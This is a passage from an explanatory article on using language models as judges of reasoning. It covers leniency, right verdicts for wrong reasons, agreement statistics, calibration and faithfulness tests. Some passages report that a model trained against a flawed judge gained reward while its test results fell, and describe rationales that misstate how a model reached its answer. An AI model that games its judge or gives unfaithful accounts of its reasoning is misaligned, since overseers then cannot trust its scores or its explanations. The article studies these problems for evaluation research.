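Qwen3-8B became much more lenient and also seems to have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Claude became stricter, and its agreement with the correct labels rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. Tu and colleagues interpret this as a strong judge making good use of the reasoning, but most of the answers were wrong, so a judge could raise its agreement just by rejecting more of them. Measured by d′, none of the three stronger judges got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their small declines could be due to chance, since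 there were only 116 right answers.

Claude rejected 44% of the right answers, which is a mistake if the task is to mark answers, as it was here. If the task were to score rationales, some of those rejections might be correct, because a small model that knows few of the facts could easily reach a right answer through false statements. Nobody labeled the reasoning, so the data can't show how many of the rejections were justified.

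Strong judges were not always stricter. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning instead of a small Qwen model, every judge accepted more answers after seeing it.

A further experiment suggests that judges respond to whether the reasoning is coherent as well as whether it is true. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start of the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. The share of answers GPT-4o accepted fell from 49% to 18%. When all four statements were false, it accepted 23%. Adding irrelevant statements therefore affected acceptance more than whether those statements were true. This is worrying for rationale scoring because the fluke in the coin problem is short, coherent and free of irrelevant statements.

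### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can also give the right score without finding the error. For instance, it might mark down a flawed explanation for being short. An evaluator who only compared the judge's scores with human scores would conclude that the judge had worked well.

Researchers have studied this mostly with judges that compare two responses and pick the better one. Developers use such judges to train models to write responses that the judge prefers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, started from comparisons in which human experts had explained their choices. GPT-5 split each explanation into a checklist of separate reasons. Each judge then gave its verdict and its five main reasons, and another model matched those reasons to the checklist. A judge's rationale consistency is the average share of the human reasons that it recovers.

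This is recall, as in MedCaseReasoning, but with two safeguards. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so a single vague remark can't earn credit several times. The limit of five stops a judge from raising its score by listing every possible reason.

In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a 100-character limit. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both correctly preferred the second response. The experts gave four reasons, including that the first response never named the product and exceeded 100 characters. o3 counted the characters, identified the missing name and matched three of the four reasons. o3-mini matched none, and it chose the second response partly for its heading, "Under 100 Characters", without checking whether the heading was accurate.

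Across the benchmark, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. This score measures recall, so the other 60% are human reasons the model missed, which doesn't mean that the reasons it gave were wrong.

Wang, Liu and colleagues call the combination of right verdicts and unmatched reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. Nothing in the o3-mini example suggests pretense, and the explanation is simply that checking a heading is easier than counting characters.

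In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used pairs of answers in which one had a planted error. For the pairs in a hard subset that a judge had decided correctly, they checked whether its explanation identified the relevant fault or criterion. Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations did so in 83.3% of cases, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's did in only 44.4%.

A judge choosing between two responses will get some verdicts right by luck. If a judge with 75% accuracy guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, a third of its right verdicts would be lucky guesses. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of right verdicts whose reasons did not match a gold rationale, which it calls spurious correctness. On one benchmark, the judges Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had almost the same accuracy, 74.1% and 74.7%. Qwen's reasons failed to match in 40.0% of its right verdicts,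 not far above what guessing would predict, but RRM's failed to match in 59.0%.

The difference mattered when Lai and colleagues used each judge to train the same small model. The model improved on tests of science, coding and instruction-following with Qwen as the judge, but with RRM its test results got worse while its rewards kept rising. This is only one pair of judges, and they differ in other ways, but the result is what one would expect if the model was learning to earn high scores from a judge whose preferences rested on poor reasoning.

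Training a judge only on whether its verdicts are right can make its reasons worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues observed a decline in rationale consistency under such training. When they rewarded matching reasons as well, they reversed the decline and raised consistency from 25% to 37%. Lai and colleagues found a similar pattern for Qwen3-14B:

| Qwen3-14B as judge | Right verdicts | Right verdicts with mismatched reasons | Verdict and reasons both right |
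|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| Trained on verdicts only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% |

Training on verdicts alone slightly improved the larger model's accuracy but made its reasons worse. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the rate of mismatched reasons on the same benchmark fell from 45.8% to 44.6%. Both models did better when the training also rewarded reasons.

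Gemini 3 Pro wrote the gold rationales, partly by combining human reviews, and also decided whether a judge's reasons matched them. It had the lowest rate of mismatched reasons of all the models, at 5.6%. Lai and colleagues checked its matching decisions against human annotators, but the trained judges may still have learned both to reason better and to reason like Gemini.

### What helps

Training judges on their reasons has the best evidence behind it, but most evaluators use an off-the-shelf judge and can only change the prompt. Prompt changes have a mixed record. In RealMath-Eval, Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points on 28.7% of the student solutions. This rose to 34.8% when the prompt added an explicit verification phase, and to 31.2% when several copies of the judge voted. When the judge was given two marked solutions to the same problem as examples, its exact agreement with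 the expert did not exceed 40%.

Cai and colleagues had somewhat more success with two instructions, which they tested on ten judges shown persuasive explanations. Telling the judge to decide conservatively increased its rejection of wrong answers by a relative 25%, and having it answer the question first increased it by a relative 13%. Gemma 3-12B gained 22.7 percentage points from the conservative instruction, while InternVL3.5-8B lost one point, so an evaluator would have to test such an instruction on the particular judge. The test should include sound rationales, because a stricter judge may just reject more explanations of every kind.

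Hiding the final answer, as Brittlebench does, may not stop it from raising the grade, because the judge can often infer it. Hiding it could even raise the fluke's grade. Without "so 3/8", the explanation reads "Three tosses, eight outcomes", and a judge with the gold rationale might match the three and the eight to "three of the eight outcomes". The experiments in RealMath-Eval did not test hiding the answer, so they can't show whether the benefit outweighs the risk.

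Another common suggestion is to grade correctness, clarity and reasoning separately. The identical marks from Nagarkar and colleagues' judge suggest that listing separate criteria in one prompt is not enough, and the step-by-step points in RealMath-Eval didn't prevent over-scoring either. Using a separate call for each criterion, with only the material that criterion needs, would at least stop one mark from influencing the next, but it would not help a judge that can't find the error.

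Before asking for a score, an evaluator can also ask the judge to find the first error, which is the task annotators had in *ProcessBench*. The judge then has to point to a particular step, and a person can check whether that step is wrong. But the judges in RealMath-Eval already had to identify correct and incorrect reasoning before scoring, and Gemini still gave 11 out of 14 after naming the key error. The prompt therefore also needs a rule for how an error limits the score. One such rule would cap the score at 2 out of 5 if the answer depends on an invalid step, even if the answer is correct and the rationale reads well.

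## How reliable a 1-to-5 rating is

A cap on the score for invalid arguments only helps if the judge applies it consistently and as an expert would. Evaluators can check whether a judge gives the same rationale the same score twice, whether different judges agree, and whether judges agree with experts. Good results on the first two checks don't guarantee agreement with experts. If two judges give every rationale a 4, each is consistent and they agree perfectly, but their scores don't distinguish good rationales from bad ones.

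### Four measures of agreement

Exact agreement is the share of rationales that two raters score the same. Evaluators often also report the share scored within one point. Neither measure corrects for chance, and on a five-point scale it is easy to be within one point. For example, a judge that always answers 3 is within one point of every score except 1 and 5.

Rank correlation measures whether two raters put the rationales in the same order. To calculate the usual version, Spearman's ρ, the evaluator replaces each rater's scores with ranks, gives tied scores their average rank, and computes the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks. A judge that always scores one point too low therefore still gets a perfect correlation of 1.

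The intraclass correlation, or ICC, falls when one rater is consistently harsher than another. For n rationales and k raters, the version for the absolute agreement of single ratings is:

ICC = (M_I − M_E) / (M_I + (k − 1)M_E + (k/n)(M_R − M_E))

M_I measures how much the average score varies between rationales, M_R how much it varies between raters, and M_E the remaining variation. The ICC is close to 1 when scores differ mainly because the rationales differ.

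Quadratic weighted kappa adapts Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected measure that Krumdick and colleagues used, to scores that have an order:

κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²O_ij / Σ(i − j)²E_ij

O_ij is the share of rationales that the expert scores i and the judge scores j. E_ij is the share expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated, which is the expert's share of i's times the judge's share of j's. Because the difference between scores is squared, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

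For example, suppose experts give ten rationales 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and a judge gives every one a 4. The squared differences are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 4, 9 and 9, and their average is 2.6. Shuffling the judge's scores would change nothing, since they are all 4s, so the average expected by chance is also 2.6. Kappa is therefore 1 − 2.6/2.6 = 0, which means the judge agrees with the experts no better than chance.

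A harsh judge might instead give the same rationales 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, one point below the experts wherever the scale allows. The average squared difference from their ratings is 0.8, compared with 3.84 expected by chance, so the judge's kappa is 0.79.

| Measure | Always gives a 4 | One point too harsh |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 30% | 20% |
| Within one point | 70% | 100% |
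| Spearman's ρ | Undefined | 0.99 |
| ICC | 0 | 0.81 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0 | 0.79 |

Judged by exact agreement alone, the constant judge looks better, although the harsh judge is far more useful.

A milder version of this problem occurs in real data. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the average ratings of twelve graduate students with those of six models on samples from six benchmarks. On a 0-to-5 scale, the two averages were closest for MT-Bench, the conversational test, differing by about 0.4 points, but MT-Bench also had the lowest ICC, 0.52. A test of sentence similarity had a slightly larger difference, about 0.5 points, but an ICC of 0.91. A small average difference is weaker evidence of agreement when most of the items deserve similar scores.

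Kappa also depends on how widely the scores are spread. In *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hauck, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) had a model rate answers to German questions about a fictional world from 1 to 5 against a gold answer. One author then rated 50 of the answers by hand. The two sets of scores matched exactly in 66% of cases and were within one point in 90%, and the weighted kappa, calculated from their table of results, is 0.84. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge's scores on a five-level scale matched the combined ratings of five experts exactly in 66.7% of 135 cases and were within one point in 98.5%, yet kappa was also 0.84.

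Hauck and colleagues' judge thus made more large errors but had the same kappa. One reason is that ten of the 50 answers came from systems that could not look anything up, and more than 80% of such systems' answers got a 1. A sample with many obvious 1s and 5s has a high expected disagreement, which makes the actual disagreement look small. In four of the five large errors, the judge gave a 1 to an answer that the human rated 3 or 4. Its instructions were to give a 1 to any answer that seemed to contradict the gold answer, a rule much like level 1 of OMIBench's alignment scale.

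### Judges agree with themselves and with each other

Repeatability is usually the highest of the three kinds of agreement. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small judge models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each scored 300 responses three times on a 0-to-100 scale. Nine people scored the same responses. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen for 92.3%.

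The ordinary correlation between the two judges' scores was 0.53, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.28 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen. Llama was the more repeatable judge, but its scores were further from the human scores, averaging 23 points higher. On mathematics questions, Llama's correlation with the human scores was 0.03, while Qwen's was 0.51.

Disagreement among the human raters can't explain these low correlations, since the ratings of any two of them correlated at 0.97 on average, which is very high for open-ended text. The test was unusual, though, because a tiny GPT-2 model wrote the responses, half of them were under about 80 characters, and both judges were far weaker than the ones most evaluators would now use.

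Stronger judges do much better, but they still tend to agree with each other more than people do. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered ten questions about online comments, such as how insulting or respectful each one was. On nine of the ten questions, the models agreed with each other more than human raters did. Their average weighted kappa with the median human answer ranged from 0.92 for respect to 0.70 for hate speech. Hate speech was also one of the questions they agreed on most, so strong agreement between judges was a poor guide to agreement with people.

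*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, compares three judges with three human raters on 300 outputs. The correlation was 0.83 between judges, 0.71 between human raters, and about 0.65 between judges and human raters. Judges agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with each other, so they were not much worse than another human rater would have been.

How closely judges agree with people also depends on what they rate. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the same five judges and three people rated the same answers under different rubrics. Agreement between judges and people was 88% of the agreement among people for task quality, but only 58% and 66% for two more subjective rubrics.

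Human agreement is a sensible benchmark for a judge, provided the judge and the humans are compared against the same thing. An average of many people's ratings is less noisy than one person's, so a judge no better than a person can still agree with the average more than two people agree with each other. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a judge correlated at 0.715 with the average of 16 experts, while pairs of experts correlated at only 0.158. If the experts are interchangeable, one of them would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. The judge still did better than that, but the gap is much smaller than the one between the two published figures.

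### Changing the scale, the order or the labels

Li, Zhao and colleagues had people and models score the same 150 items on three scales. The intraclass correlation (ICC) between the average human and average model scores was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.840 on the 0-to-100 scale and 0.805 on the 0-to-10 scale.

This is modest support for a short scale. The raters could use fractions, so the 0-to-5 scale wasn't limited to six levels, and the gap between the best two scales is small for 150 items. The 0-to-5 scale did best on four of the six benchmarks, while 0 to 10 did best on MT-Bench. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that the best range varied with the judge and the dataset. The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of scale. On the 0-to-5 scale, GPT-4o's ICC with the human average was 0.82 and Mistral 7B's was 0.60.

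Even with the same five levels, small changes to the prompt can change the scores. For Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, the starting point was a prompt that described the levels from 1 to 5 and had no reference answer. They then changed one thing at a time and counted how many scores differed. These are the results for two of their five judges on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 responses with human scores:

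| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Levels listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 46.2% |
| Levels listed in random order | 22.6% | 34.9% |
| Letters E to A instead of numbers | 18.2% | 30.5% |
| Roman numerals instead of numbers | 16.5% | 33.0% |
| Reference answer added, marked as a 5 | 45.5% | 36.5% |

Across all judges and datasets, changing the order or labels altered between 16% and 52% of scores. Most of the changes must have been small, since GPT-4o's scores moved by only 0.29 points on average when the order was reversed, and its correlation with human scores went from 0.57 to 0.58. So these changes may not matter much for a benchmark average, but they can alter the score of any one rationale.

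Adding a reference answer, by contrast, gives the judge new information. A reference marked as a 5 generally brought the scores closer to human ones. But when the reference was marked from 1 to 4, three of the judges tended to give other responses scores close to the reference's. An evaluator with a gold rationale should therefore present it as an example of a 5, and be careful about adding a single example of a 3.

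Li, Dou and colleagues didn't compare these changes with a second run of the original prompt, so some scores might have changed even with the same prompt. Kim, Kim and colleagues included that comparison in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026). They reversed the scale, so that 1 was excellent and 5 very poor, then converted each reversed score s back to the original scale as 6 − s. They used seven judges on five benchmarks, with the randomness of the output set to zero.

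When the judges graded twice with the original prompt, 64% to 98% of the scores matched, with the lowest figure on a ten-point scale. Reversing the scale lowered agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark and left it unchanged in the other. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B matched 97.7% of its earlier scores when the prompt was repeated and 80.8% when the scale was reversed. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%. Gemma was more consistent than GPT-5.4 with the same prompt, but reversing the scale affected it more.

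*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judge models prefer particular places in the list of score levels. It used ten orders in which each score appeared twice in each place, so a judge with no such preference would pick each place about 20% of the time. On the news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last place 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B instead favored the first place, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B picked places nearly evenly.

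When one prompt covered several criteria, moving a criterion up or down the list also changed its average score by as much as 0.8 points on a five-point scale. This is relevant to prompts like OMIBench's quality prompt, which requires scores on five dimensions and an overall score in one reply.

Xu and colleagues also tried changing the prompt. Telling the judge to ignore the order made almost no difference, but adding worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

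### What the average of a set of ratings means

A 1-to-5 rating is ordinal, meaning its levels are ordered but not necessarily evenly spaced. A model can average 3 because all its rationales got a 3, or because half got a 1 and half got a 5. Hauck and colleagues' best system averaged 3.9 on 585 questions, but only 63 of its answers got a 4, while 323 got a 5 and 80 got a 1.

Averaging ratings also treats every step on the scale as the same size. On OMIBench's alignment scale, a 4 differs from a 5 only by some harmless additions, whereas a 2 uses significantly different logic from the reference and a 3 uses its main evidence. An evaluator could reasonably consider the step from 2 to 3 much larger than the step from 4 to 5 and value the five levels at 0, 10, 60, 90 and 100. Suppose half of model A's ratings are 5s and half are 2s, while model B gets only 3s. A has the higher mean rating, 3.5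 to 3, but with the evaluator's values A averages 55 and B averages 60, so B ranks higher.

To check whether a ranking could be reversed like this, the evaluator can compare the share of each model's ratings at or above each level from 2 to 5. If one model's share is at least as high in all four comparisons, its mean will be at least as high under any values that keep the levels in order. Hauck and colleagues' best system passes this test against the runner-up, but neither of two others passes it against the other. The system that reasoned in English had a higher mean than the one that reasoned in German (3.47 to 3.41) and more 5s (229 to 201), but the German one had slightly more answers rated 3 or higher (434 to 429). Their ranking therefore depends on how much each step on the scale is worth.

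Psychologists have argued for decades about whether the steps on a rating scale can be treated as equal. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, looked at articles in three leading journals that mentioned Likert scales, the agree-to-disagree scales common in surveys. Every article that analyzed ordinal data treated it as metric, meaning that the steps were equal. Liddell and Kruschke show that this can lead researchers to find differences that don't exist, miss real ones, and even reverse which group has the higher average. They add that there is no sure way to detect these errors using a metric analysis alone.

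Their alternative is the ordered-probit model, which assumes that each rating comes from a hidden continuous quality. Cut-offs divide that quality into levels, and the model estimates their positions from the data, so they needn't be evenly spaced. If quality is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation 1, and c₂ and c₃ are the cut-offs below and above level 3, the chance of a 3 is Φ(c₃ − μ) − Φ(c₂ − μ), where Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x. *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology* is a tutorial on this family of models. Howcroft and Rieser simulated human evaluations of language systems in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* and found that ordinal models were better at detecting small differences, especially when the ratings were noisy.

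Other methodologists think the danger is overstated, and cite studies going back to the 1930s in which ordinary methods worked well on such data. A large difference between two models will usually remain under any reasonable spacing of the scale's steps, but many leaderboard differences are a tenth of a point or less, and these may not. An evaluator can still publish a mean if readers can also see the distribution of ratings. The ICC and quadratic weighted kappa also treat the steps as equal, so they don't avoid the problem.

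### Clustered scores and the judge's probabilities

Judges often use only part of the scale. Li, Dou and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the responses, while GPT-4o and Mistral Small tended to give a 4. Some ties are unavoidable with five levels, and *Beyond correlation* (2024) points out that at least 20 of any 100 items must share a score. When most items have the same score, a rank correlation depends on the few that have a different one.

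An evaluator can often get more information from the same judge by using the probabilities that the language model assigns to the five scores. Normally the judge returns the most likely score or one drawn at random according to those probabilities. The evaluator can instead calculate the expected score, Σkp_k, where p_k is the probability of score k.

Suppose a judge gives one rationale a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 2. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the expected scores are 4.4 and 3.2. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes this argument for using expected scores. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that expected scores consistently worked better than the most likely score, and Liu and colleagues found that they usually did. So even if a judge always answers 4, its probabilities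 might contain some useful information.

Having the judge reason before it scores reduces this benefit, because most of the probability then falls on one score. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, leaving out the reasoning spread the probabilities more widely and often improved the results. It may not help when the judge has to find an invalid step in a mathematical argument, because the judge probably needs to work through the steps. If the judge has to reason first, or its developer doesn't release the probabilities, the evaluator can run it several times and use the share of runs that gave each score instead.

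Like any other mean, an expected score treats the steps between ratings as equal. It also can't correct for an error the judge missed. A judge that mistakes the fluke in the coin problem for a sound argument will put most of its probability on high scores.

### Several judges or several calls

Averaging repeated calls reduces a judge's random variation but not its consistent biases. Xu and colleagues found that the average of ten readings of each response, each in a different order, correlated better with human ratings than a single reading did. Ten readings in the same order gave only 8% of that improvement, while three different orders gave 70% and five gave 87%. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones.

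The benefit was mostly limited to judges with a strong preference for certain positions. Kim and colleagues, who averaged one normal and one reversed reading, found even less benefit. In 20 combinations of judge and benchmark, the mixture was never reliably better than both two normal readings and two reversed ones. Changing the order takes little effort and is worth trying, but an evaluator should check the result against human scores.

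Different judges can correct each other only if they make different mistakes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about this many independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges on a classification task, so the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would keep the total below 1/0.391, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges that compared pairs of responses were worth 3.51.

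Neither panel gave 1-to-5 ratings, so the numbers could differ for rationale scores. The problem is probably at least as serious for a right answer with wrong reasoning, because the correct answer could mislead all the judges at once. In that case, the evaluator may learn more from 50 expert ratings than from adding a tenth judge.

### Calibrating a judge against expert ratings

An evaluator can also use a sample of expert ratings to correct a judge's scores. The simplest method is to replace each score with the average expert rating of the sampled answers that the judge gave that score. In Hauck and colleagues' sample of 50, answers that the judge rated 1 had an average human rating of 1.65, and those it rated 5 averaged 4.78. Correcting every score would narrow the gap between their best two systems from 0.19 points to 0.15. But the sample has only one answer that the judge rated 2 and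 five that it rated 4, so the correction is very uncertain.

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) describes a more flexible method, which treats the human's and the judge's scores as coming from hidden continuous values and lets features of the response raise or lower the judge's value. An ordinal model then uses the human-graded sample to predict the human score. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) trains a small neural network to predict human judges' ratings.

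If different judges grade different models, the evaluator also has to allow for some judges being harsher than others. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the many-facet Rasch model for this. For each step up the scale, the log odds of getting the higher of the two scores instead of the lower one are:

θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is the ability of the model being graded, δ the difficulty of the question, α the harshness of the judge and τ the difficulty of that step. Since each step has its own τ, the steps don't have to be equal. Including α removes the advantage of having a lenient judge, as long as the judges have enough questions or models in common to estimate their harshness.

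Calibration works well for the judge in the earlier example that was one point too harsh, because almost every score needs the same correction. It does little for the judge that always gives a 4, since replacing each 4 with the experts' average of 3.2 corrects the mean but still gives every rationale the same score. A single correction can also fail if the judge is lenient mainly toward right answers. The evaluator would then need to calibrate right and wrong answers separately, and recalibrate for a new model that gets many more answers right.

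### What to report with the scores

Readers need to know how many rationales got each score, separately for right and wrong answers. They can then calculate the mean, see whether the scores cluster, and count the right answers whose rationales scored 1 or 2.

The evaluator should also report agreement with experts separately for right and wrong answers. Suppose experts give the rationales for five right answers 5, 5, 4, 4 and 3, and those for five wrong answers 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. A judge that ignores the reasoning and checks only the final answer gives every right answer a 4 and every wrong one a 2. All ten scores are within one point of the experts', and the weighted kappa is 0.80, which most evaluators would consider good. But within each group the judge gives every rationale the same score, so its kappa is 0.

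Expert ratings usually vary less within each group than across both, so kappa can fall somewhat within a group even for a good judge. It helps to have two experts grade the same rationales and report their agreement within each group as well.

Evaluators should also explain how they chose the sample. A random sample may contain few low scores, but using equal numbers of low, middle and high scores changes the statistics. The M-GATE researchers describe their balanced sample as a harder test than the usual sample, where most scores are high. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) warns that a similar sample raised its agreement statistics by widening the range of scores. Both can be true, because a judge that favors high scores has fewer exact matches in a balanced sample, while a wider range tends to raise correlations and kappa.

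Each figure needs a margin of error. Hauck and colleagues' exact agreement of 66% comes from 50 answers, so its 95% interval runs from about 53% to 79%. For kappa or a mean rating, an evaluator can use the bootstrap, which means drawing many new samples of the same size from the original questions, with repeats allowed, and seeing how much the result varies. Each question drawn should bring all its ratings with it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* includes a test in which ten judges cast 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of responses. Counting these votes as 1,000 independent observations makes the result look far more certain than 100 pairs can justify.

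## Plausible and faithful rationales

A judge can agree closely with experts and still be unable to tell how a model reached its answer, because it sees only the text the model wrote. In the coin problem, one model might count the sequences with two heads, while another remembers from its training that the answer is 3/8. If both then write out the count, their rationales look the same.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives definitions that researchers still use. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. The terms are older than the paper, which traces "faithful interpretability" back to 1985. Jacovi and Goldberg complained that many researchers confused the two properties or never said which one they were measuring. In one of their examples, a judge sees a model's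 prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since the court could rely on reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction.

Correctness is a third property: whether the statements in a rationale are true and its steps valid. All three can come apart, even in the coin problem:

| What the model did | What it wrote | Correct? | Plausible? | Faithful? | Likely alignment score |
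|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted the sequences | "HHT, HTH and THH, out of eight, so 3/8" | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Remembered 3/8 | "HHT, HTH and THH, out of eight, so 3/8" | Yes | Yes | No | 5 |
| Divided the number of tosses by eight | "Three tosses, eight outcomes, so 3/8" | No | To a hasty reader | Yes | 1 or 2 |
| Guessed | "I guessed 3/8" | Gives no argument | No | Yes | 1 |

The rationale in the second row is a valid proof, but it is unfaithful as an account of how the model got 3/8. This matters to someone who wants to predict how the model will do on other problems, but not to a student who wants to learn how to solve this one.

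People also give convincing reasons that can't be the real ones. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) cites research in which people justified choices after experimenters had secretly manipulated the outcome.

### Why a gold rationale can't measure faithfulness

The first two rows of the table contain identical text, so a judge has no basis for scoring them differently. A stronger judge or a better gold rationale wouldn't help, because nothing the judge reads differs between the two models. A gold rationale describes how someone can solve the problem, and its writer didn't know what this particular model would do.

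Jacovi and Goldberg reject this kind of comparison as a test of faithfulness. They argue that people can't recognize a faithful explanation by reading it, since anyone who already understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject gold labels, because these reflect what people think the model should have done. An explanation method should be able to explain a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones.

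A rationale score can be a good guide to accuracy without measuring faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's output by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, but they could not tell from the highlights which words the model had used. Similarly, if highly rated rationales tend to accompany right answers, the ratings are useful for predicting accuracy, but the rationales may still be unfaithful.

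The "faithfulness to the answer" criterion in the quality prompt from Chen and colleagues measures only whether the rationale supports the answer. It covers how the answer "is (or would be) derived", so a rationale can meet it by describing a derivation that the model never performed. The rationale "I guessed 3/8" would get a 1 for not explaining the answer, or perhaps a 2, the level for rationales that rely heavily on speculation. A rationale that truthfully reports a guess therefore scores far below one that presents a remembered answer as a calculation.

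A low score on this criterion can still be informative. If a rationale leads to 1/2 and the model answers 3/8, the model can't have got its answer just by following the rationale. A high score rules out little beyond this kind of contradiction.

### Changing the reasoning

To test faithfulness, researchers have to change something and see how the model responds. The main tests are:

| Test | What researchers change | What they measure | What they can infer |
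|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting | They stop the reasoning early or replace it with dots | Whether the answer changes | If it doesn't, the model didn't need the missing text |
| Adding a mistake | They put an error in one step and let the model continue | Whether the answer changes | If it does, the answer depends on what the text says |
| Paraphrasing | They reword part of the reasoning | Whether the answer stays the same | If it doesn't, the wording matters as well as the meaning |
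| Unlearning | They train the model to forget the knowledge behind a step | Whether the answer changes | If it does, the model was probably using that knowledge |
| Adding a cue | They add a hint that favors a particular answer | Whether the rationale mentions the hint when the answer switches | If it doesn't, the rationale leaves out something that affected the answer |
| Reversing the question | They swap the two things that the question compares | Whether the two answers contradict each other | If they regularly do, at least one rationale doesn't give the rule behind the answers |

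*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) used an early form of the cutting test, stopping the model's reasoning after each sentence and having it answer immediately. If later sentences no longer change the answer, the reasoning is probably post hoc, meaning that the model wrote it after settling on the answer. The paper warns that post hoc reasoning isn't necessarily unfaithful, and that other reasoning isn't necessarily faithful. A model might count the three sequences internally before writing anything and then write down that same count. No cut would change its answer, but the rationale would still be accurate.

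Models often settle on an answer well before they finish writing. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), about 32% to 67% of the reasoning on a group of hard benchmarks came after the last change in the model's predicted answer. Some of that text could be the model checking its answer, which is a legitimate part of solving a problem even if the answer stays the same.

Researchers can also measure smaller effects than a change of answer. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, calculate how much less likely the original answer becomes:

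faithfulness score = z − z′

Here z is a normalized score for the model's original answer with the reasoning intact, and z′ is the score for the same answer after the change. If cutting the reasoning lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3, the result is 0.6. If the score stays at 0.9, the result is 0, and the reasoning counts as unfaithful.

This scoring has a problem when the change is a planted mistake. A model that corrects the mistake will keep its original answer, and so will a model whose answer doesn't depend on its reasoning, so both get a score near 0.

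The problem is serious for reasoning models, which are good at recovering from mistakes. The evidence comes from *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* by von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), who used 1,157 problems in mathematics, science and logic that all nine of their open models had solved. They interrupted each model's own reasoning at one of five points, made one of seven changes, and let the model continue eight times, which produced about 2.9 million continuations. The changes included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia and a paraphrase of everything so far.

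A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of its eight continuations ended in the right answer. Most models were close to perfect on this measure for most of the changes, but the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worse. The two strongest stayed above 99% accuracy even after five successive wrong steps, separated by some of their own reasoning.

In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a result 12 less than nine times the number. (The number is 64, since 564 = 9 × 64 − 12.) The researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. The model wrote, "Wait, no, that's not quite right," and went back to the equation in the problem. Its answer didn't depend on the false rule, but the text shows why. This reasoning shouldn't be called unfaithful, and von Recum and colleagues present their results as a measure of robustness instead.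 A model that recovered without comment would be more suspicious. If it wrote that there were six outcomes and then answered 3/8, something other than the written steps must have produced the answer. So someone has to read the continuation as well as check the answer.

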